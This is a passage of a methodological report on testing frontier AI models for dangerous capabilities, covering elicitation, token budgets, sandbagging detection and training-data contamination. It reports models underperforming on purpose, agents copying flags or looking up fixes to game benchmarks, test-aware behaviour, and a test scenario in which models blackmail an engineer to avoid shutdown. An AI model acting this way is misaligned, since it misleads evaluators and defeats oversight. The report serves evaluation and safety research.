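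On computing budgets, the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a score that was still rising when the test stopped as "a lower bound, not the ceiling". In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim describes only a test configuration if it omits how the testers drew out the capability. In the academic papers they audited, only 21.2% of the full texts on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

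The missing step can be written as an inequality:

x ≤ u ≤ x + m < t

Here x is the testers' score, u is the best score the relevant user could get in the period the claim covers, m is a safety margin and t is the threshold. Since x comes from the test and t from the developer's rule, the elicitation entry has to support the middle step, u ≤ x + m. In the invented evaluation, x is 10% and t is 20%, so the developer has to argue that the relevant user could not beat the testers' score by 10 points.

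### What can hold a score down

Several ordinary faults can keep a model's score below its ability:

- The model refuses the task as harmful, and the log records a failure.
- The scaffold is weak. A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it the task, runs its commands and returns the results.
- The budget is small. Testers cap how many tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes), steps or attempts the model may use.
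- Nobody has fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, for this kind of work.
- The test environment is broken.

METR (2024) published example guidelines that deal with most of these faults, and later measurements have added to them. In order, a tester should:

1. Name the user whose effort the test has to match, and the period that the claim covers.
2. Test a version of the model that does not refuse and has had suitable training.
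3. Raise the budget until scores level off.
4. Compare the setup with the best results from outside.
5. Read the failed runs and correct those that failed for spurious reasons.
6. Add a safety margin for what remains.

METR called its guidelines informed guesses, and at the time it had not run a full evaluation by them.

### Whose effort, and until when

The safety claim in the invented case concerns a technical non-expert, so the evaluation may not need clever prompts or custom tools. It does need a large token budget, because anyone can buy tokens. AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks, one of them a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. According to AISI's *Evidence for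 inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

People who can download or steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can also fine-tune it, so testers have to fine-tune it too. METR adds that a widely deployed model has many users trying many different approaches. The test then has to match the most successful users, which is much harder than matching a typical one.

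An elicitation claim needs an end date, such as the next scheduled evaluation, because a model can become more useful to an attacker after release while its weights stay the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), which scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, gives better scaffolds as one reason to update safeguards on an unchanged model. Tokens also get cheaper. In a forum discussion of *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, one participant points out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on its release date. The claim also needs a list of events that would reopen it early, such as a new scaffold that does much better on a public test.

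### A version that does not refuse

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much refusals can lower estimates of a model's dangerous abilities. It estimates effective dangerous ability by multiplying a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects by the share of harmful requests it complies with. The researchers compared this estimate before and after removing the safeguards from openly released Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards raised effective ability substantially, and the gap was wider for larger models. The product of two proxies is a rough measure, but the result suggests that a developer who tests only the release version will underestimate the dangerous abilities of its larger models the most.

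When a model stays on the developer's servers, outside testers depend on the developer for such a version. OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. METR tested under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account.

Preparing a model for testing takes more than removing refusals. METR (2024) measured what training and scaffolding add, using 195 moderately easy tasks and agents built on GPT-4. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks, and the trained model completed 30%. METR's better prompts, better tools and extra computation raised this to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so 5% may be too low. These models are old, but the pattern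 is useful to testers. Skipping basic training lowered the score far more than skipping METR's refinements did.

If a developer has several versions of a model, METR advises using the one that scores highest or justifying the choice of a subset. This matters if the developer has built a specialised version for its own use. A participant in the same forum discussion says, without giving examples, that companies sometimes have such versions and do not seem to test them.

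### Raising the budget until scores level off

Testers can measure how a score depends on budget from a single set of long runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. They recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. Counting only the successes within a given number of tokens gives the score at that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this kind of paired comparison between budgets because the model, tasks and runs stay the same and only the cut-off changes.

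McFadyen and colleagues judge whether a curve has levelled off by comparing the score y at the cap B with the score at half the cap:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. Growth is treated as weak if g is below 1 point.

| Benchmark | Tokens per attempt, usual budget to cap | Average gain | Models still above the 1-point line at the cap |
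|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | A minority |
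| Capture-the-flag tasks | Cap of 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated corporate attack) | Cap of 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

Hacking is among the areas where a small token budget most understates a model's ability. AISI suggests that extra tokens help where a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. In the cyber runs, AISI also told the model whether it had succeeded. This probably doesn't make the results unrealistic, because an attacker usually finds that out too.

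In AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. To illustrate this for decision-makers, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30% at 50 million.

A fixed token cap also affects the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in step with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon at 80% reliability from about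 2 hours to 14.

Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so a developer can't reuse the last release's budget without rechecking it. Some tests are also too easy for some models. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of its narrow cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. An inability argument based on such tasks fails for these models at any budget.

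Not every study finds that a larger token budget helps much. METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon on software tasks barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that extra spending raised scores on Cybench unevenly and did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive work. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget gave it only a negligible gain. Running out of tokens therefore doesn't prove that a larger budget would have helped, and the tester has to raise the cap to find out.

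METR (2026), in a note on measuring ability, points out that if the curve never flattens, the "score at the plateau" in step 3 does not exist. An alternative is to fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. METR describes this as a measure of cost-efficiency, but it also suits an inability argument well. The invented developer could report what it costs for the model to solve 12 tasks, and readers could judge whether a non-expert would pay that much.

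The threshold has to come from the same kind of test as the score being compared with it. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, warns that the best result from several long attempts cannot be plotted on the same axis as the result of a single attempt at a fixed budget. If the 20% threshold came from an older model's single short attempt at each task, the developer should run that model again at the new budget before comparing the two models.

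### Comparing the setup with outside results

A curve can level off because the scaffold is poor. Testers can check for this by comparing their setup with other people's. Measured differences between setups range from none to very large.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts per question, using three scaffolds: a simple loop of thinking and acting, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points across scaffolds when he excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the same questions varied by only 6 points. He had wrongly predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The result is limited because reasoning was off for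 every model, and because the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the gap.

Starace also cites a 2025 comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. With a safety threshold between those two scores, the model would have fallen below it under light elicitation and above it under heavy elicitation.

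METR concluded that its two general scaffolds were not holding back Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 on its software tasks. It compared them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. Across many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat it 14.5% of the time for GPT-5. This is good evidence for METR's setup but little evidence about anyone else's.

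The hypothetical developer's 60 tasks are private, so there are no outside scores to compare against. The developer could run the same setup on a public set such as Cybench and compare the result with the best published score for the same model at a similar budget. If no outsider has tested the new model yet, the developer can use an older model instead. METR's guidelines recommend running this check on a reference model in any case.

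### Reading the failed runs

METR's guidelines sort the causes of failure into three groups and treat each differently.

- A spurious failure has an obvious fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, a crashed server, or a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left. The tester fixes it and reruns the task, patches it and lets the run continue, or counts the run as a success.
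- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The tester tries to remove it on a separate set of practice tasks, and leaves any that remain in the test itself.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example. The tester can treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and accept what is left.

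A failure is probably spurious if it recurs in the same direction and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it. Testers could use their discretion here to keep the score down, so METR treats a score that falls after they exclude or rerun some attempts as a sign of gaming. Low success on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation.

The procedure leaves a record that outsiders can check. For every failed run, the developer writes a short account of what went wrong and assigns a category, and a reviewer can compare these with the transcripts. The invented developer would have to write 54 such accounts.

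When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, it looked for tasks on which they did far worse than its own scaffolds and read those transcripts. It found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it scored those runs again. Reading only the transcripts where results differed saves time, but it would miss any fault that made both kinds of scaffold fail. Reading every failure avoids this, and 54 transcripts are few enough to read.

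### Safety margins and the question of enough

Even after this work, someone outside may draw more ability out of the model than the evaluators did. Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. METR proposes a margin for later improvements by the developer or by people who steal the model, but it does not give a number that others could adopt. One guide is the 8 points that METR's own refinements added to GPT-4 agents' scores, though METR warns that its tasks were not dangerous ones and that it left many techniques untried.

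Testers can also size a margin by converting later improvements into training compute. In a preliminary forum write-up, Eli and Joel define the gain from an improvement, such as a new tool, as the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same effect. This would let testers compare very different improvements on one scale, though Eli and Joel warn that their write-up contains a lot of guesswork.

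There is no agreed rule for when elicitation is finished, and the proposed rules address different questions. Under METR's rule, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to get a higher score. The declaration takes little effort, but it depends on the testers' imagination and honesty.

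AISI looks for the point where extra tokens stop letting the model solve new tasks, and calls this a minimum informative budget. But if each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points to the model's score, each further point takes more tokens than the last, and the score may still be rising at the largest budget a tester can afford.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is very high at tiny budgets, falls as successes appear, and rises again once extra tokens go to runs that won't succeed. The budget where it is lowest is an efficient one. But efficiency is a weak standard for a safety claim, because an attacker who wants one break-in may be willing to spend more than that.

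How much testing is enough depends on the safety claim. If the claim concerns a specific kind of user, testers can stop once they have clearly exceeded that user's means. If it concerns whatever the model could do in anyone's hands, as it must for a model that people can download, no amount of testing can show that its abilities were fully drawn out, so the argument has to rely more on the safety margin.

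### When the model may be holding back

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. A model that underperforms on purpose could still score low after every step above. Sandbagging in this sense requires a model to recognise that it is being tested and to act on that, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 models bears on both.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not assess the model properly. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 did, according to the online notes *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic attributed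 this mainly to more refusals and different wording, so the rise may not mean that the model reasons about tests much more often.

There is less evidence that models act on test awareness in capability tests. In an experiment quoted in a thread by Ivanov, researchers planted false labels about the type of test in some tasks. GPT-5 refused more often when the label mentioned dangerous cyber abilities. It rarely mentioned the label in its answer, although its reasoning contained signs that it knew it was in a test. The news site Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, a model tried to game the result but was wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples. None of these observations shows a released model quietly lowering its score on a developer's real dangerous-capability test. But the GPT-5 experiment shows that a label on a task can change a score, so testers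 should remove such labels where possible and treat a refusal as a missing measurement.

To find out how well these checks work, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues made some in 2024 by training models to do well only when the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many the researchers used. If the testers could at least recognise good answers, rewarding those answers in training also recovered most of the ability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is therefore least reliable where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human demonstrator.

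Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder version of the exercise with two opposing teams. One team trained five models, two of which held back on some tests, and the other had to identify those two without knowing how the models had been trained. The second team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one that held back. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

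The same study's most useful result for a confidence argument is that training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model that was holding back. The second team still did badly because training sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in score did not show which models had been sandbagging. A developer making an inability claim doesn't need to know that. It needs only a score that sandbagging has not lowered, so it can use the score after training whatever caused any rise. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to developers in the short term.

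The demonstrations must come from the same kind of task as the test, since training on other tasks did not work. For the invented evaluation, this means setting aside a few similar tasks, with solutions, that are not among the 60. The result also has limits. These models were trained to hide their ability, and a model that held back through its own reasoning might be harder to unlock. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models and one team of detectors, all on tests with clear right answers, and they offer no statistical guarantee.

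Reading a model's reasoning is the other main check. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what we know about sandbagging comes from this method, and warns that competition could push developers towards models whose reasoning people cannot read. It adds that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously.

METR's 2024 guidelines suggest that testers try their whole procedure on a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless given the password. This check deserves wider use. If the team recovers the ability without the password, it has evidence that the procedure works, at least against that kind of hiding. If it doesn't, a low score on the real model is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

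### The elicitation entry for the invented evaluation

Suppose the developer now works through the steps. Its first test allowed 2 million tokens per attempt, and the model solved 6 of the 60 tasks. The developer tests a version that does not refuse, finds that its scaffold matches outside results on a public benchmark, and reads all 54 failures without finding a spurious one. Training the model on solutions to similar tasks makes no difference. The developer then raises the budget to 20 million tokens, and the model solves 10 tasks, 9 of them within the first 10 million tokens.

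The curve has not levelled off. The model solved one more task in the last doubling, a gain of 1.7 points, so g is about 5.5 points per tenfold increase, far above the 1-point threshold. With 60 tasks and one attempt each, a single late success is enough to exceed that threshold, so the developer would need several attempts per task to measure the slope well.

The score of 16.7% is still under 20%, so it still counts as "inability" under the developer's rule, but the margin has shrunk from five tasks to one. If the score kept rising by four tasks for each tenfold increase in budget, the model would reach the threshold of 12 tasks at 10^(2/4), or about 3.2, times this budget. That is roughly 63 million tokens, which at AISI's prices would probably cost not much more than $10 an attempt. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, but they are the only evidence the developer has, and they show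 the score rising toward the threshold.

| Blank in the elicitation entry | What the developer can write |
|---|---|
| Claim that survives | With this scaffold and up to 20 million tokens per attempt, the model solves fewer than 12 of the 60 tasks |
| Grounds | Version without refusals, outside comparison, accounts of all failed runs, training on similar tasks |
| Doubt that remains | Nobody has measured the score above 20 million tokens, and the trend reaches 12 tasks at about 63 million |
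| Reason for accepting the doubt | None yet |

The surviving claim is weaker than the developer's original claim, which covered everything a non-expert could get out of the model. Neither of Hawkins and colleagues' grounds for accepting a deficit applies. The trend makes counter-evidence likely, and the safety argument has no other support that would survive it. Capping each user at 20 million tokens would bring the product closer to the weaker claim, but the developer would have to show that users couldn't get around the cap by splitting work between sessions or accounts.

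Testing with a larger token budget would be cheap. If costs grew in proportion to the budget, five attempts at each of the 60 tasks with 200 million tokens would cost about $12,000. If the score levelled off at 10 or 11, the developer could extend its claim to any budget that a non-expert is likely to pay for, though with almost no margin for better scaffolds. If the score reached 12, the inability argument would fail, and the developer would have to base its safety case on its safeguards.

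## Checking whether the model had seen the test material

Contamination usually makes a score too high, unlike weak elicitation, which makes it too low. In the invented hacking evaluation, a score that is too high is a cautious error because it overstates the danger. But developers also use scores to follow trends, compare models with people and show that models behave well, and contamination can make a model look safer in all three uses.

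Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data. The definition covers the first three of these routes, and the other two have similar effects:

- The training data contains the test items, with or without their answers.
- It contains published solutions. Competitors in hacking contests often post write-ups that explain how they solved each task.
- It contains near-copies. After the release of a German and English model, outsiders found paraphrased questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, in its published training data. Some were machine translations into German. The developers disclosed this in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026).
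- The developer trained the model on similar tasks. Some teams use contest write-ups as the main training data for hacking agents, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that their training and test tasks may come from the same contests.
- The model finds the answer during the test, on the web or in a file that the testers left behind. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, calls this solution contamination. It can happen even if the testers wrote the tasks after the model's release.

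Training on similar tasks is the hardest kind of exposure to judge, because a model may gain real skill or only learn the format. The hypothetical developer deliberately trained on such tasks to find the upper limit of the model's ability.

The effect of live web access on scores varies widely. CAISI searched its Cybench transcripts and found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 tasks by finding the answer online. o3 had solved one this way, and the other models it checked had solved none. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) reports that a hacking agent's success rate on an older public set rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it was given a web search tool. The logs contained 71 attempts to copy a flag or use a write-up. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the flag. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)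 reports inflation of up to 4% on medical questions.

Switching off the web would stop a model from looking up solutions, but Lee and colleagues object that human players and real attackers also search the web. A test meant to show that a model lacks an ability therefore does a poor job of eliciting that ability if the model has no web access. It is better to keep the web on and block pages that contain solutions. Anthropic did something similar after finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers on BrowseComp, a web research test, in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran the questions, and the model still got 8 of them right.

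### Detection methods and their limits

Searching the training data is the most direct method, but usually only the developer can do it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports searching an open model's training data and measuring how scores changed when the test items were removed. Some scores fell substantially, including those on DROP, a reading test. The data also contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but training on it had not raised the score. A match therefore proves exposure but doesn't show how much it affected the score. Simple text searches also miss paraphrases and translations. The German and English model's developers tracked its test scores through the last phase of training and saw no suspicious jump on GPQA.

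Some models can be prompted to reproduce their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, let it write past the end of its answer, and counted the test items that it reproduced in full. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with the reference solutions. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%. Reproducing a complete item is strong evidence of exposure, but a model that reproduces none may still have seen the test.

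The researchers then recomputed each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four. This correction is cautious for comparing models' capabilities but dangerous in an inability argument, because it can understate what a model can do. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66%, and it is hard to believe that the model could write only 4% of those short programs unaided.

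Testers can also compare a model's performance on tasks published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Lee and colleagues ran agents on contest tasks from 2017 to 2023 and on five live contests in 2025. The agents solved 14.4% of the older tasks and 6.3% of the new ones. Memorization may explain the gap, but the live contests may have been harder. Cutoff dates can also be misleading because developers may use newer data in later stages of training.

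Freshly written parallel items give a closer comparison because each one matches an original. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
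| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops could come from leaked test items or from heavy training on similar tasks, and some alterations may have made the tasks harder. Altered items can also understate ability. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict a rule that Kimi K3.1 seemed to remember from the hidden tests, and the model kept applying the old rule. A model that fails an altered task for this reason might have solved an unfamiliar one. Wholly new tasks are therefore safer than edited ones for supporting an inability claim.

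Transcripts sometimes contain signs that a model is recalling test material. In one Terminal-Bench task, a model must harmonise a tune for four voices, and the instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so the match alone could be a good guess. But an automatic judge found that the model also stated hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, and its predecessor did so on 1.

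In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) audited 1,435 attempts by six models at hacking tasks. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed a visible exploit. Few of the rest were clearly recalled. In 127 cases the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, and human reviewers judged that the model had worked out 115 of these flags and remembered 9. This method will miss a model that remembers a write-up and then carries out its steps, because the transcript looks like a genuine solution.

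Private test sets prevent contamination instead of detecting it. The US standards agency NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps its data away from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Developers can still train on similar tasks, though, and outsiders can't check the quality of the private ones. Tasks also stop being fully private once a tester sends them to a model on the developer's servers.

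### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had released in 2024. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in open-source software, and the model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the decision: models' exposure to the tasks in training, and faulty tests.

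To look for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details that the questioned model could only know from training. A judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number. OpenAI does not report what share of the 500 tasks showed exposure.

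To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation and so rejected other correct fixes.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.
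- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. Still, it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

Faulty tests lower a score and exposure raises it, but the two effects do not cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. If the 82 faulty tasks could be passed only with such knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement to raise it.

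*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of contamination on scores by removing contaminated tasks from the ten best entries on two public leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. Some of the fall may reflect differences in difficulty between the removed and remaining tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Models can also find answers to the benchmark during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding company Cursor, Jain reports that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro came from looking up the fix. *SWE-Bench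 Pro V2* (2026), which describes the rebuilt benchmark, disabled web tools in the Claude and GPT runs.

### Published solutions in the invented evaluation

The invented developer keeps its 60 tasks private, but it adapted 10 of them from past contests, and competitors have posted solutions to those 10. In the first run, with 2 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 4 of the 10 (40%) and 2 of the other 50 (4%). If the two groups were equally difficult, chance alone would put 4 or more of the 6 solved tasks among the 10 about once in 200 times. The 10 adapted tasks might also be easier, which the developer could check by testing an older model that finished training before the solutions were posted.

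The model solved between 2 and 6 tasks by its own skill, depending on how many of the four successes came from memory. Even 6 is below the threshold of 12, so the result supports the inability claim and the developer does not have to find out the exact number. The developer should keep reporting 6, because removing the four would lower the score based on a guess. Memory may also be useful to an attacker, because a model that remembers a published exploit can help a non-expert use it against unpatched systems.

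The same scores are a poor basis for estimating a trend or comparing the model with people. The next table adds invented results on the same tasks for an earlier model, a later model and apprentices. The earlier model finished training before the write-ups appeared, the developer will filter the write-ups out of the later model's training data, and the apprentices read them while practising.

| Who took the test | 10 published tasks | 50 unpublished tasks | Total |
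|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0 | 2 | 2 (3.3%) |
| Current model | 4 | 2 | 6 (10%) |
| Later model | 0 | 5 | 5 (8.3%) |
| Human apprentices, on average | 8 | 4 | 12 (20%) |

The totals suggest that ability tripled between the earlier and current models and then fell slightly. On the unpublished tasks, ability stayed the same and then more than doubled. A developer who watched only the totals would raise the alarm one model too early and then relax when ability had actually increased.

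The comparison with people also makes the model look safer than it is. On the tasks that were new to both, the later model solved 10% and the apprentices solved 8%, so the model is at least as good as an apprentice on unfamiliar tasks. The safety argument is wrong on this point because it relies on the apprentices' 20% as a threshold, which looks sensible and which the model scores well under.

The token-budget curve is also a trend, so the developer should split it into published and unpublished tasks too. At 20 million tokens the model solved 10 tasks, four more than before. If those four are among the 50 unpublished tasks, its score on the unpublished set tripled. If they are among the published ones, the extra tokens may only have given it more chances to reconstruct what it had read.

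### Tests of good behaviour

Suppose the developer also claims that its model refuses harmful requests. Contamination is dangerous here because it can make the model look safer than it is. The model refuses 98% of 200 prompts from a published test, but only 85% of 200 new prompts that staff wrote to match them in subject and severity. Someone who read only the first result would expect 2 failures in every 100 harmful requests, when the better estimate is 15.

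Such overlap can easily happen by accident, since refusal training and refusal tests often draw on the same public collections. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a project on refusal training, found 37 of the 440 prompts in a published refusal test in its own training set. The team tested on the other 403, which excluded the shared prompts but not prompts that merely resemble the training data.

The 13-point gap could also arise if the staff's prompts are harder than the published ones. If an older model refuses both sets equally often, difficulty probably does not explain the gap. In either case, the safety claim should rest on the 85%, because real users will mostly send prompts that the model has not seen.

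In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the same worry about alignment tests, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend. She writes that companies report results on these tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

Anthropic has evidence that training a model on material similar to a test can improve its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test that puts a model in invented dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas, and the best version of this training cut the rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to about 1% but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. They call such training risky because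 it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on examples of the model advising users on their own ethical problems did as well on the test with far less data, and also did better in an audit.

Other results differ on how far good behaviour spreads. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the benefits of training on documents about aligned AI faded as the tests grew less like the training material. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to improve several public safety benchmarks at once, and the best methods also improved a benchmark that the researchers had held back. Training towards published tests can therefore improve results on other tests too, but a developer has to measure how far the gains carry over in its own model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests alongside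 monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or systems try to provoke bad behaviour.

### What the developer can claim and an outsider can check

For the hacking test, the developer can claim that exposure to published solutions did not push the score below the model's real ability. The evidence is the split between published and unpublished tasks, a search of the training data for all 60, and a reading of the successful transcripts. The model may have recognised the tasks and held back, but training it on solved examples did not raise its score, which is some evidence against this. The search may also have missed near-copies among the 50, but this matters little, because removing memorised successes could only take the score further below 12. This is Hawkins and colleagues' low-sensitivity ground for accepting a deficit, and it covers only the inability claim, not the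 trend or the comparison with apprentices.

For the refusal test, the developer can claim only that the model refuses about 85% of new prompts of this kind. With 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 89%. The report can include the 98% from the published test to show how much that test overstates the refusal rate.

An outsider without the training data can still do several things:

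- Compare the date on which each task or solution became public with the model's stated cutoff.
- Write new items, run them beside the published ones, and run both on an older model to check that they are equally difficult.
- Ask the model to complete or recite test items, or let a base model write on past its answer.
- Read the transcripts, if the developer provides them, for web lookups and for details that the task never gave.

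An outsider can show that the model saw a test item by getting the model to recite it. If none of the checks find exposure, the model may still have trained on paraphrases or very similar tasks, and the outsider has to rely on the developer's word. Outsiders cannot run most of these checks on a private test set. In that case, the most useful thing to request is separate scores for tasks with and without public solutions, which the developer can publish without revealing any tasks.

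## Measuring and correcting grader error

In the invented developer's log, the scoring program recorded 6 solved tasks and 54 failures. The grader entry in the confidence argument is the claim that the program was accurate enough for the true number of solved tasks to be below 12. Staff have already read all 54 failures, but they knew the program's verdicts and were looking for what the model had done wrong, so they could easily have overlooked a success that the program rejected.

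### How graders fail

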